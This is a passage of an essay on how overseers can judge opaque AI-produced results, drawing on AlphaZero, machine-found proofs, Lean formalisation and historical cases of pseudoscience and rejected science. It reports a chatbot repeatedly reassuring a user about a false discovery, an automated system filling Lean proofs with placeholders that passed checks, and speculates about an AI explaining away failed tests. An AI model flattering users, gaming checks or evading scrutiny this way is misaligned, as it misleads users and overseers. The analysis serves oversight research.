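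When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores a tree of possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line it preferred with lines that it explored but valued less. At each step t, the network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, zₜ. They searched for a list of weights v that satisfies

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

where + marks the preferred line, − marks a weaker one, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. They chose the v whose weights had the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero and keeps the concept simple. The weighted sum then measures something that AlphaZero's chosen line has more of throughout. It could be a familiar quality, such as how active the pieces are, or one that has no name. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

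The researchers focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker. If a concept explains such a disagreement, AlphaZero probably learned it late.

This search produces many useless lists of weights, including some that fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore showed people a concept only if they could first teach it to another AI. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so students were learning more from the selected positions than good chess in general.

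The teaching test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty test then removed 27.1% of those left. It discarded concepts that could be reconstructed as well from the network's activity on human games as from its activity on AlphaZero's own games. At these rates, fewer than 20 of 1,000 candidates would pass both tests. The experiment with people can therefore show that some machine concepts are teachable, but not that most are.

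The four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
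| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

(The journal's table gives the last score as 7 of 15, but its stated gain of 6 points fits 7 of 16.)

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers to 24. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, these results give a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported.

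The experiment also had no control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, as some student models had, so the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think such experienced players are less prone to it. The puzzles may also have varied in difficulty. Answers were marked correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, which would be a poor standard if AlphaZero's strength were in doubt. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

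In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, which tempts Black to attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. This takes an extra move, but the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better. With the pawn still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose. One grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying this concept and two of four afterward.

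Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess. AlphaZero combined them in a position where human principles advise against it. This supports the March commenter's guess that a strange concept arises from the interaction of more familiar ones. But Schut and colleagues admit that they find it hard to say what the puzzles for this concept have in common. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, it was by studying examples of something nobody could define. A simulated human might likewise learn more from a set of worked experiments than from an explanation.

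In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a grandmaster-level chess network. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers that account for its strength. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or may store familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

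### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles partly because describing a new concept in existing words makes it look like an old one. They suggest that a truly novel concept may need a new term.

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, made this the basis of a research programme in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They propose inventing words for human concepts that models should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn. To teach a language model a new word, they add it to the vocabulary and adjust only the numbers that represent it until requests containing the word produce the desired behaviour. In their first demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of a model's answers and another made the answers more varied.

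In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues asked models to describe the new words in ordinary language. They tested each description by putting it into a request in place of the word and measuring whether it produced the same behaviour. This is a small version of the rerun. Some descriptions passed even though they contained words that seemed to people unrelated to the concept. A simulated human could therefore repeat a result from an explanation that would teach a real person nothing.

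Most of the words in these experiments stand for things people already recognise, such as length and flattery, so the method has not yet been tested on a concept that no human has. A label alone would not have helped the physicists puzzled by Wood's bands, because they needed to know what was oscillating.

### A counterexample that fits on three lines

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps, which are rules that send each point of a space to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible near each point, meaning that two points very close together never land in the same place. The conjecture was that if polynomials define such a map, it is also reversible as a whole.

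In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that the AI model Claude Fable had found. It takes the point (x, y, z) to a point with the coordinates

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this with school algebra. For instance, the last formula at (1, −3/2, 13/2) gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

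Mathematicians accepted the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture almost at once. Several verified it independently, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) published a computer-checked version, dated the day of the announcement, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

But the formula alone was not an explanation. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". In the same article, Eva Roytburg's *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says that understanding something means fitting it in your brain so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea. By that standard, a person can rerun the calculation without understanding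 the result, because they still need the formula.

Terence Tao tried to supply the idea behind the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. Such a map consists of three polynomials, each with only 120 coefficients to adjust. Its Jacobian determinant could have about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them have to be zero. The cancellation therefore looks like a miracle, and a blind search would be very unlikely to find it.

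Tao's account, which builds on explanations that others had found, starts from multiplying polynomials. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be written as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one in three ways, since any of the three brackets can be the linear factor. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic, so the cubic alone doesn't determine the pair. But someone who knows roughly which pair it was can recover it exactly. If the linear factor had its root near 1, then after a small change the cubic still has one root near 1, and that root belongs to the linear factor. This works as long as the two factors share no root, which Tao ensures with an extra condition that also fixes their scale.

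Multiplication can therefore be reversed locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires. The remaining difficulty is that the pairs of factors don't form ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao takes a slice of them that does after a change of variables, and recovers essentially the original formula. The calculation shows that this slice works, but Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why it does.

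Within about two days, experts could reconstruct most of what had looked like a miracle. Tao used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations. How much remains to explain depends on what counts as an explanation. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen use simple properties to explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but they say that explaining the numbers in front of those combinations is an open problem. Tao's construction produces those numbers, though partly by calculation.

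Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude, answering from memory, wrongly replied that no counterexample existed and the conjecture was still open. Cook's question didn't include the formula, so Claude had nothing to check. But a simulated human with fixed weights could similarly refuse a plan because it contradicts what experts believed when its training ended, so it should do the algebra before consulting its memory.

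### What a proof assistant checks

Few results are as easy to check as three polynomials. For long arguments, mathematicians increasingly use proof assistants, programs in which a person or an AI writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language. A small core program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof and whether or not anybody understands it. Cook (2026) notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing such proofs was extremely tedious until very recently. AI systems now do much of that work.

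The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with part of the fluid reaching infinite speed. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it can. Quanta Magazine reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof. It involves a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out, which Smithsonian Magazine compared to spaghetti. OpenAI published a proof for human readers and another in the proof assistant Lean. *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, in The Next Web, reports that the Lean proof took a further 17 hours.

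The Lean version mattered most for correctness. Scientific American wrote that it "all but guarantees" the result. The rest of the early coverage was largely about who deserved credit, not what mathematicians had learned from the argument. A picture of a stretching vortex shows what kind of event occurs but not why the equations allow it, and rerunning Lean would not explain that either.

Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. In its natural-number arithmetic, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, because there are no negative natural numbers and Lean's designers had to choose some value. A careless statement that contains a subtraction can therefore be provable for a reason unrelated to the intended claim.

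The official Navier–Stokes prize problem has four versions, labelled A to D. OpenAI's September proof covers C and D, which allow an outside force to act on the fluid. Someone who read only the headline might believe that it also covered A and B, which concern fluids with no outside force.

*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes worse mismatches in attempts to formalise another AI result. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. One research team used an automated system to translate the disproof into Lean. Lean's library lacked the necessary number theory, so the system filled the gap with placeholder structures that passed the check but proved nothing. Another team completed its version by assuming the two deepest results that the argument needs. That was legitimate because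 the assumptions were visible in the theorem, but the check showed only that the conclusion holds if they are true.

A proof assistant is the strictest way available to rerun a proof. It can settle whether the steps follow, which experts sometimes argue about for years, as they have over Shinichi Mochizuki's disputed proof of the abc conjecture. Somebody still has to read the definitions, the assumptions and the statement, but this is usually far less work than following the proof.

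However, the Jacobian and Navier–Stokes problems were both stated in terms mathematicians already knew, and only the solutions were strange. In Byrnes's example, the proposal itself contains the strange term. An overseer who doesn't know what a "metastable covalent plasma flux resonance" is cannot judge whether a formal definition captures it. The overseer could still check a theorem whose conclusion uses familiar words, such as a limit on the temperature the device can reach. But that theorem would depend on assumptions about the physical world, which Lean cannot test.

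The Erdős disproof also shows how people can make a machine's argument usable. On the day of the announcement, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and translated it into their own terms. Park points out that they had to discuss, simplify and improve it before their field could absorb it. They recognised its tools because number theorists had spent a century developing them.

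### An experiment that looked impossible

Some of the clearest cases in physics come from quantum optics. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts of algorithms that surprised their makers. In some of them, programs proposed experiments that researchers first dismissed as impossible and later validated.

Mario Krenn and colleagues in Vienna developed one such program, MELVIN. It combined simulated crystals, mirrors and other optical parts, calculated what light each arrangement would produce, and kept the arrangements that reached a chosen target. The targets were entangled photons, particles of light whose measured properties are linked more closely than classical physics allows. MELVIN also stored useful combinations as new parts for later searches.

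Krenn and colleagues found a general technique by studying the output of such a search, and described it in *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2017). Two crystals can each emit a pair of photons that are not entangled. If the beams overlap so exactly that no measurement could reveal which crystal a pair came from, the pair's quantum state combines both possibilities, which can entangle the photons. Physicists could then use the technique to design new experiments without running the program.

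This case suits the March proposal well. The designs followed from standard quantum mechanics, so a simulator that other people had written could confirm them even when they seemed wrong to experts. People then extracted a concept from the successful designs and used it elsewhere. But the designs, like the surface plasmon, needed only physics that the simulator included.

Dharna and colleagues also give David Silver's account of Move 37, the AlphaGo move that experts took for a mistake. Players had learned to make this kind of move, a shoulder hit, only on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Some wondered whether the person placing the stones had misplaced one. According to Silver, who led the project, professionals now consider the move reasonable and also study opening patterns that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, invented. They could learn this gradually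 because a bad move in Go loses only a game.

### Whether science needs more than correct results

The argument over results that nobody can follow is older than modern AI. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the infinite number of possible maps to a list of cases that was too long for a person to check, so they had a computer check it.

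The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that nobody could read through and check the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem, and that accepting it meant relying on something like an experiment. Others replied that mathematicians already trusted long calculations and results that they had not checked themselves. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof in the proof assistant Coq. His version removed most of the remaining doubt about the original program, but it did not give a shorter explanation of why four colours suffice.

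In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) think mathematicians accepted the computer proof partly because people had designed its strategy and understood the program that checked the cases. An AI's proof may follow no strategy that any human understands. They therefore separate verified findings, whose correctness people have checked by accepted methods, from understood findings, which members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. They believe science aims at human understanding, and would count a verified finding only as potential progress until people understand it.

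Their reasons don't depend on AI making mistakes. They imagine an oracle that always answers correctly but never explains. They think people should use a vaccine it provides, but nobody would know why the vaccine works or how to carry on if the oracle disappeared. Understanding also lets a society notice when a system fails in a new situation or has been pursuing something other than what people want. This reason is the most relevant to oversight because an AI can be excellent at science without sharing its overseer's aims.

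Some philosophers instead hold that reliability is enough. Heidari and Mohseni cite Ortmann, who argues that people may rely on AI if they have established that it is reliable. They also consider the objection that everyone already depends on experts, since a patient who takes a doctor's advice rarely understands the biochemistry. They reply that somebody in the community does understand it, and others can question that person. This reply works for most medicine but less well for general anaesthesia, which doctors used for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism. Heidari and Mohseni's framework allows such uses if people label the finding as verified but not understood.

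Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, raise the more radical possibility that AI systems will develop mathematics they can explain to each other but not to people, and that trying to understand it "might just slow down progress". They don't adopt this view, and maintain that physics still needs explicit theories that experiments can refute. They also ask how anyone would recognise such a discovery, and suggest measuring how far it compresses existing knowledge. An overseer could use such a measure without understanding the concept, but a shorter description of old data may still predict new experiments badly.

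Accurate prediction does not prove that a concept is correct. Ptolemy described the bending of light quite accurately even though he believed that people see by sending out rays from their eyes. A neural network can similarly forecast well without representing the true mechanism. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, compares this to chess, where people trust an engine's move because the engine wins. Jeannot worries that scientists who trusted an opaque theory in the same way would not know when it stopped working.

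A chess engine has been tested in millions of games under rules that never change, whereas a new theory has passed only the experiments that people have tried. An overseer most needs to know what would happen in the experiments nobody has tried. The case for accepting results that nobody understands is much stronger in mathematics, because a proof covers every case its statement mentions.

The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to. Heidari and Mohseni would let people use a verified result immediately, but want papers to state when an argument relies on a finding that nobody understands. They would prioritize explaining findings whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse. The harder disagreement is about who pays for the explanations when the results already work, and Heidari and Mohseni concede that the money could otherwise go to new discoveries.

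### What each rule would have accepted

These cases allow a rough comparison of two rules for an overseer. Under the first, the overseer accepts a result only if they understand it at first sight. Under the second, they accept any result that someone can repeat.

| Result | What a rerun involves | Rule that demands understanding | Rule that demands only a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's chess plans | Playing on against a strong opponent | Rejects many | Accepts |
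| Jacobian counterexample | A page of algebra | Rejects | Accepts |
| Navier–Stokes proof | Running Lean | Rejects until experts have studied it | Accepts |
| Surprising optics designs | Simulating them, then building them | Rejects | Accepts |
| Four-colour theorem | Running the program again | Accepts the strategy but not the list of cases | Accepts |
| Placeholder version of the Erdős disproof | Running Lean | Rejects | Accepts by mistake |

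The rule that demands understanding works badly if the overseer must judge at first sight, but much better if the overseer can wait. Under this rule, the overseer would have accepted the optics designs once Krenn and colleagues had worked out the technique, and most of the Jacobian construction after about two days. The overseer might never accept some of AlphaZero's plans, because even Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what united them. The long list of cases in the four-colour proof would also still fail by Buzzard's standard.

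Every sound result in the table passes the rule that requires only a rerun, but so does the empty formalisation. Checking what the formal structures stood for would have exposed the problem. This takes some understanding of number theory, though less than the disproof does. A workable rule for mathematics might therefore require people to understand the statement and its assumptions, and leave the proof to the machine.

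This comparison makes rerunning look better than it is, because people remember and write about strange results that turned out to be correct. It doesn't show how many empty concepts would pass, and the value of a successful rerun depends mostly on that number. The reruns also needed unusually few resources and carried little risk compared with the first full test of a new nanotechnology.

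## When sound ideas look like pseudoscience, and the reverse

Testing the rule "reject what you cannot understand or repeat" also requires examples of empty ideas that won support and sound ideas that experts rejected. The rule is ambiguous, because an overseer could require that a plan be both understood and successfully repeated, or accept a plan that meets at least one of these conditions.

### Torsion fields

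The March commenter's example of nonsense dates from the 1980s, when a group of Soviet physicists led by Anatoly Akimov and Gennady Shipov proposed that the spin of particles, a quantum property loosely like rotation, produces a field that carries information through empty space at up to a billion times the speed of light. They took the name "torsion" from Einstein–Cartan theory, a respectable extension of general relativity in which spin gives space-time a property called torsion. An overseer who asked where the concept came from would therefore have found precursors in real physics.

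In 1987 the proponents asked the Soviet Ministry of Defence to pay for research into detecting and destroying missiles and submarines from afar, and into influencing the minds of troops. The government reportedly allocated 500 million roubles. The physicist Eugene Alexandrov publicly called the work a fraud in 1991, and the research centre closed. But Russia's science ministry funded Akimov and Shipov from 1992 to 1995, and its defence ministry funded them in 1996 and 1997.

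The proponents held that the field does not interact with matter, but also that devices made of matter can easily produce and detect it. A careful reader could have found this problem without any equipment.

Some of the claims were also easy to test. In 1994 a private group called VENT announced that exposing copper to a torsion generator cut its electrical resistivity to as little as one-eightieth of the normal value. It asked the Russian government to fund a factory. Independent testers measured exposed and unexposed samples while a VENT representative watched. They found resistivities of 2.08 and 2.05 in the same units, each uncertain by 0.02, and both samples conducted worse than ordinary industrial copper. Such a test takes perhaps a day, and the tester needs only an untreated sample for comparison and doesn't have to know what a torsion field is.

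In another test, in May 2008, Russia launched a satellite with an experimental torsion engine that was supposed to produce thrust without expelling anything. Eduard Kruglyakov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, concluded that the engine had not changed the satellite's orbit by even a micron. Three years later, Thailand's national research council approved about $130,000 for torsion research. A failed rerun protects an overseer only if the people who decide on funding pay attention to it.

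The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that an observation could refute it. By that standard, VENT's claim about copper was scientific even though it was false. Larry Laudan objected in 1983 that Popper's criterion gives scientific status to any crank who makes a claim that others can show to be wrong. He advised philosophers to stop trying to define what counts as science and ask how good the evidence for each claim is. His advice is more useful to an overseer, who can ask what the resonance should do to a treated sample and an untreated one without first deciding whether the idea is scientific.

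Popper's criterion still helps if the overseer applies it before the test. Boudry, one of McGinn's critics, wrote with Johan Braeckman about "immunizing strategies", ways of explaining away failures in advance. Some believers in psychic powers, for example, hold that the presence of a sceptic suppresses them. An AI could defend a resonance in the same way, by blaming each failed rerun on an impure sample. The overseer can make this harder by having the AI state beforehand which results would count against the concept.

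### The Bogdanov papers

Physicists rejected torsion fields while ministries paid for them. But some physicists approved of the work of Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, twin brothers who presented science programmes on French television. The University of Burgundy gave Grichka a doctorate in 1999. Igor failed his defence, but his advisers agreed to let him have the degree if he published three articles in peer-reviewed journals. His degree then depended on writing something referees would accept, which gave him much the same incentive as an AI trained on approval.

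The brothers published five papers in 2001 and 2002, mostly about the beginning of the universe. A referee for *Classical and Quantum Gravity* called one of them "sound, original, and of interest". Roman Jackiw of MIT, who had approved Igor's thesis, told *The New York Times* that he did not understand many points in it, but that its ideas "could possibly make sense".

In October 2002 a rumour spread that the papers were a hoax, which the brothers denied. The physicist John Baez opened a public discussion online, where he and others asked them precise questions. The brothers had claimed in one paper that the plane in which a Foucault pendulum swings always lines up with the initial singularity, the point where the universe began. After several rounds of clarification, Baez worked out that this amounts to saying that any plane contains a point, because the Big Bang happened everywhere and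 so every plane passes through it. That is true, but it cannot explain inertia, the subject of the paper.

Baez traced a strange statement back to simpler ones, which is what the March commenter hopes a simulated human could do. This is a useful test because most concepts don't become trivial when traced back this way. But it took a physicist who would not accept a vague answer, and earlier readers had been less demanding. Ignatios Antoniadis, who had approved Grichka's thesis, later admitted that he had read it quickly and indulgently and had been completely mistaken. Eli Hawkins, a referee for another journal, had recommended rejection, though, and found almost nothing right in one section. An internal report by France's national research agency later concluded that the theses had no scientific value.

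The papers contained no experiment to repeat, so a rule that required one would have rejected them immediately, along with most serious work on the same subject. Massimo Pigliucci, who edited a book on pseudoscience with Boudry, suggests judging a field separately on its evidence and on the quality of its theory. The papers had no evidence to judge, so they could be judged only on their theory, and someone could at least have rerun the derivations. Urs Schreiber, then a young physicist in Hamburg, tried to reconstruct the argument and found that its fourth main result contradicted its starting assumption, which he could notice only because he knew the geometry.

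### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass. He pointed to coastlines, rocks and fossils that matched across the Atlantic, including fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile known only from southern Africa and South America. Most geologists, especially in the United States, rejected the idea for about half a century.

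Their best objection was to his mechanism. Wegener suggested that tides and a slight force from the Earth's rotation drove the continents through the ocean floor. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. He was right, and modern geologists also reject the idea that continents plough through the ocean floor.

Wegener's most direct evidence would also have failed a rerun. Measurements of longitude taken decades apart seemed to show Greenland moving away from Europe by ten metres a year or more. The true rate is about two centimetres a year, so nearly all the apparent movement was error, and no instrument of the time could have detected the real movement. A simulated human that carefully repeated the measurement in 1930 would have found no drift, so a largely correct theory would have earned no reward from the rerun.

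Critics could have checked other parts of the case. Jeffreys denied that South America fits well against Africa, but in 1955 the Australian geologist Samuel Carey showed that the fit is close if one matches the edges of the continental shelves instead of the shorelines. This took careful tracing on a globe and required no theory of the Earth's interior. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit had travelled to South America in 1923 and found sequences of rock much like those at home.

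Du Toit's trip was a successful rerun, but it was weak evidence because critics could explain many of the similarities by land bridges that had since sunk. A decisive test needed a prediction that the alternatives didn't share. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, and independently Lawrence Morley, argued that if new sea floor forms at an ocean ridge and spreads outwards, it should carry matching magnetic stripes on both sides of the ridge. Surveys published in 1966 showed the symmetry clearly, and most geologists changed their minds within a few years.

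### A crystal that theory ruled out

On 8 April 1982, Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist working at a US government laboratory, aimed an electron beam at a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The beam produced sharp spots, which normally mean the atoms form a crystal. But the spots formed rings of ten, and textbooks contained a proof that no crystal could produce that pattern.

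The proof assumes that the atoms repeat on a regular grid. Suppose that turning a flat grid by an angle θ leaves it looking the same. The turn then moves every grid point to another grid point, so in coordinates based on the grid its matrix contains only whole numbers. The sum of the matrix's diagonal entries is therefore also a whole number, and for a rotation this sum is always 2 cos θ. Hence

2 cos θ = −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2

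which allows turns of 180°, 120°, 90°, 60° and 360°. A tenfold pattern needs a turn of 36°, which gives 1.618, so no regular grid can have one.

A proof assistant would accept this argument, but it did not apply to Shechtman's alloy because the alloy's atoms, though well ordered, never repeat at regular intervals. Physicists now call such materials quasicrystals. Crystallographers had wrongly assumed that every ordered solid repeats, and had built that assumption into their definition of a crystal.

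The head of Shechtman's group gave him a textbook and later asked him to leave the group. Critics reasonably suggested that several ordinary crystals had grown together at angles and imitated the forbidden symmetry. They could have tested this as Shechtman had, by examining small areas of the sample, where he found no such crystals. After he and three colleagues published in November 1984, other laboratories reproduced the pattern within weeks. The laboratories needed the recipe and an electron microscope, but not an explanation of how the atoms fitted together.

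Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, kept arguing that the material was an ordinary crystal. By 1987 researchers had grown samples large enough for precise X-ray measurements, which persuaded most of the remaining doubters, though not Pauling. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

### Mochizuki's proof

Some disputes last because nobody can agree on what would count as a successful repeat. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, more than 500 pages in total, which he said proved the abc conjecture. It concerns sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor. Let r be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. In 1 + 8 = 9 the primes are 2 and 3, so r is 6, which is less than c. According to the conjecture, c seldom exceeds r by much. For any ε > 0, only finitely many sums have

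c > r¹⁺ᵋ

Mochizuki's method, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), contains so many new concepts that few number theorists could follow it. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, describes its essential content as a comparison between the height h of an elliptic curve, a measure of how complicated the curve is, and N times that height, where N is large. If the two are equal up to a small error C, then

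N × h ≤ h + C, so h ≤ C / (N − 1)

and the height cannot exceed a fixed limit. The abc conjecture follows from limits of this kind.

The comparison uses two copies of one number system, and a link between them that raises numbers to the Nth power. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited Kyoto and concluded that the comparison fails at a step called Corollary 3.12. Very roughly, they argued that measuring both copies on the same scale makes the factor N disappear, which leaves h ≤ h + C. That is true of every height, so it does not limit any of them. In the discussion under Woit's *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (2025), James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length, likens the method to running the two sides of a faulty equation on separate computers, so that neither displays an error message.

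Mochizuki answers that the copies must keep separate labels, and that his critics have simplified IUT into a different theory. A forum thread, *Shinichi Mochizuki's abc conjecture and replication crisis in maths*, quotes him agreeing that the theory they discuss is "completely absurd and meaningless". He published the papers in 2021 in a Kyoto journal where he is editor-in-chief. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), Kirti Joshi argues that Scholze and Stix are wrong, but that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete and that Joshi's own work completes it. According to Woit, both Mochizuki and Scholze disagree with Joshi.

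A team in Japan has tried to settle the matter with the proof assistant Lean. It includes Yuichiro Hoshi, a colleague of Mochizuki's, and Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who had led a major formalisation of Scholze's work. In ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), the members say that during a year and a half of intensive study they kept returning to one point, which they can state precisely enough to formalise but cannot get past. Topaz says they do not know whether it is a gap in the proof or a limit of their own understanding. Hoshi, whose job was to explain the theory to the others, says many of them still feel "some insurmountable wall" before Corollary 3.12. The team promised a report on what it did and did not understand, and the centre released it that July as *Project LANA* (2026).

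These people are in the position of a simulated human faced with an opaque resonance, except that they are leading specialists and have an expert teacher. They also don't agree with every critic. Kiran Kedlaya, another member, thinks the apparent contradiction came from a miscommunication and that the status of the proof remains open. Mochizuki reports that his research group in Kyoto has written some Lean code. In April 2026 the code covered only the last part of the disputed step, in skeletal form, and was not ready for release. He considers the logic simple and values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it.

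A complete Lean proof would settle whether the conjecture is true, even for people who understood nothing about IUT, but the lack of one settles much less. As the mathematician Timothy Chow points out under Woit's post, nobody can formally prove that a person who claims to have a proof is bluffing. One can only disprove the theorem itself, and few mathematicians expect the abc conjecture to be false. A defender of IUT could always blame a failed formalisation on the people doing it. The team has made this harder by stating precisely where it is stuck, because others can see whether a later answer deals with that point.

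On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample, said that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture and solved many other famous problems in number theory. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), they worked "heavily heavily" with Claude. Hunt's *Levent Alpöge* (2026) reports that the 41 Lean files in the release state the theorems but have placeholders where the proofs should go. A proof of abc by another route would not show that Mochizuki's argument works. Similarly, an AI's device might work for reasons unrelated to the AI's explanation.

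How people respond to criticism is another clue to whether their ideas are sound. An anonymous mathematician commenting under Woit's post had found errors in perhaps eight to ten claimed proofs over ten years. The people who wrote the proofs usually resisted for a couple of days, agreed that there was a gap, and tried for a few months to repair it. By this standard, a dispute lasting many years is a bad sign, but Shechtman and Wegener didn't give in to their critics either, and their main ideas were right. An AI could also learn to concede gracefully even if its ideas were wrong.

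### What a repeat would have shown

| Idea | Sound? | Specialists' first reaction | Result of a repeat | Time needed | Understanding needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torsion-treated copper | No | Rejected it | No effect | About a day | Almost none |
| Bogdanov papers | No | Several approved | A contradiction in the argument | Days | A lot |
| Continental drift | Largely | Mostly rejected it | Matching rocks, no measurable movement | Months | Some geology |
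| Quasicrystals | Yes | Many rejected them | The same forbidden pattern | Weeks | Little |
| Mochizuki's proof | Disputed | Most remained unconvinced | No complete formal proof yet | Years | A lot |

An overseer who required both understanding an idea and repeating its results would have rejected torsion fields, but also continental drift until the 1960s. An overseer who required only one of the two would have accepted quasicrystals within weeks of the first paper. That overseer would also have accepted the Bogdanov papers whenever a referee wrongly believed he understood them, though Jackiw knew that he did not. A simulated human that mistakes recognising an argument's vocabulary for following the argument would make the referees' mistake on a much larger scale.

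### Breakthroughs written with chatbots

Chatbots have made impressive-looking theories much easier to produce. In August 2025 *The New York Times* described a recruiter near Toronto who spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. He came to believe that they had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break widely used encryption. He asked more than fifty times whether it was real and kept getting reassuring answers. He then described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which had not been used in the conversation, and it estimated the chance that the discovery was real at close to zero.

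One case cannot show how common this is, but it supports consulting a judge the AI has not taught. Asking the same chatbot again was no check, because each answer came after everything it had already written. For the simulated human, consulting an untaught judge means getting at least some verdicts from a copy that sees only the claim, the evidence and the proposed test.

Checking is harder when most of the machine's results are good. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% came with some Lean code, and OpenAI later retracted three of the others because of a sign error. Those three are less than 1% of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, but the count includes only errors found in the first few weeks. The post advises mathematicians to run several tests on AI-written Lean code before trusting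 it, and notes that nobody had yet done this systematically for the OpenAI papers.

For the most important results, experts have formed committees. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes five physicists and mathematicians who are guiding one machine-written proof to publication. Lean checks the steps, so they concentrate on whether the definitions and statements have their usual meaning in physics and mathematics. This is a sensible use of scarce expertise, but it takes five leading experts for a single result, even in a field where people already share definitions.

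### How much of what passes is sound

Suppose that an AI proposes 1,000 opaque plans, of which 50 are sound. If the simulated human accepts 90% of the sound ones, it accepts 45. The share of accepted plans that are sound is

45 / (45 + 950 × b)

where b is the fraction of unsound plans that it accepts.

| Unsound plans accepted | Number of unsound plans accepted | Share of accepted plans that are sound |
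|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 5 | 90% |
| 5% | about 48 | 49% |
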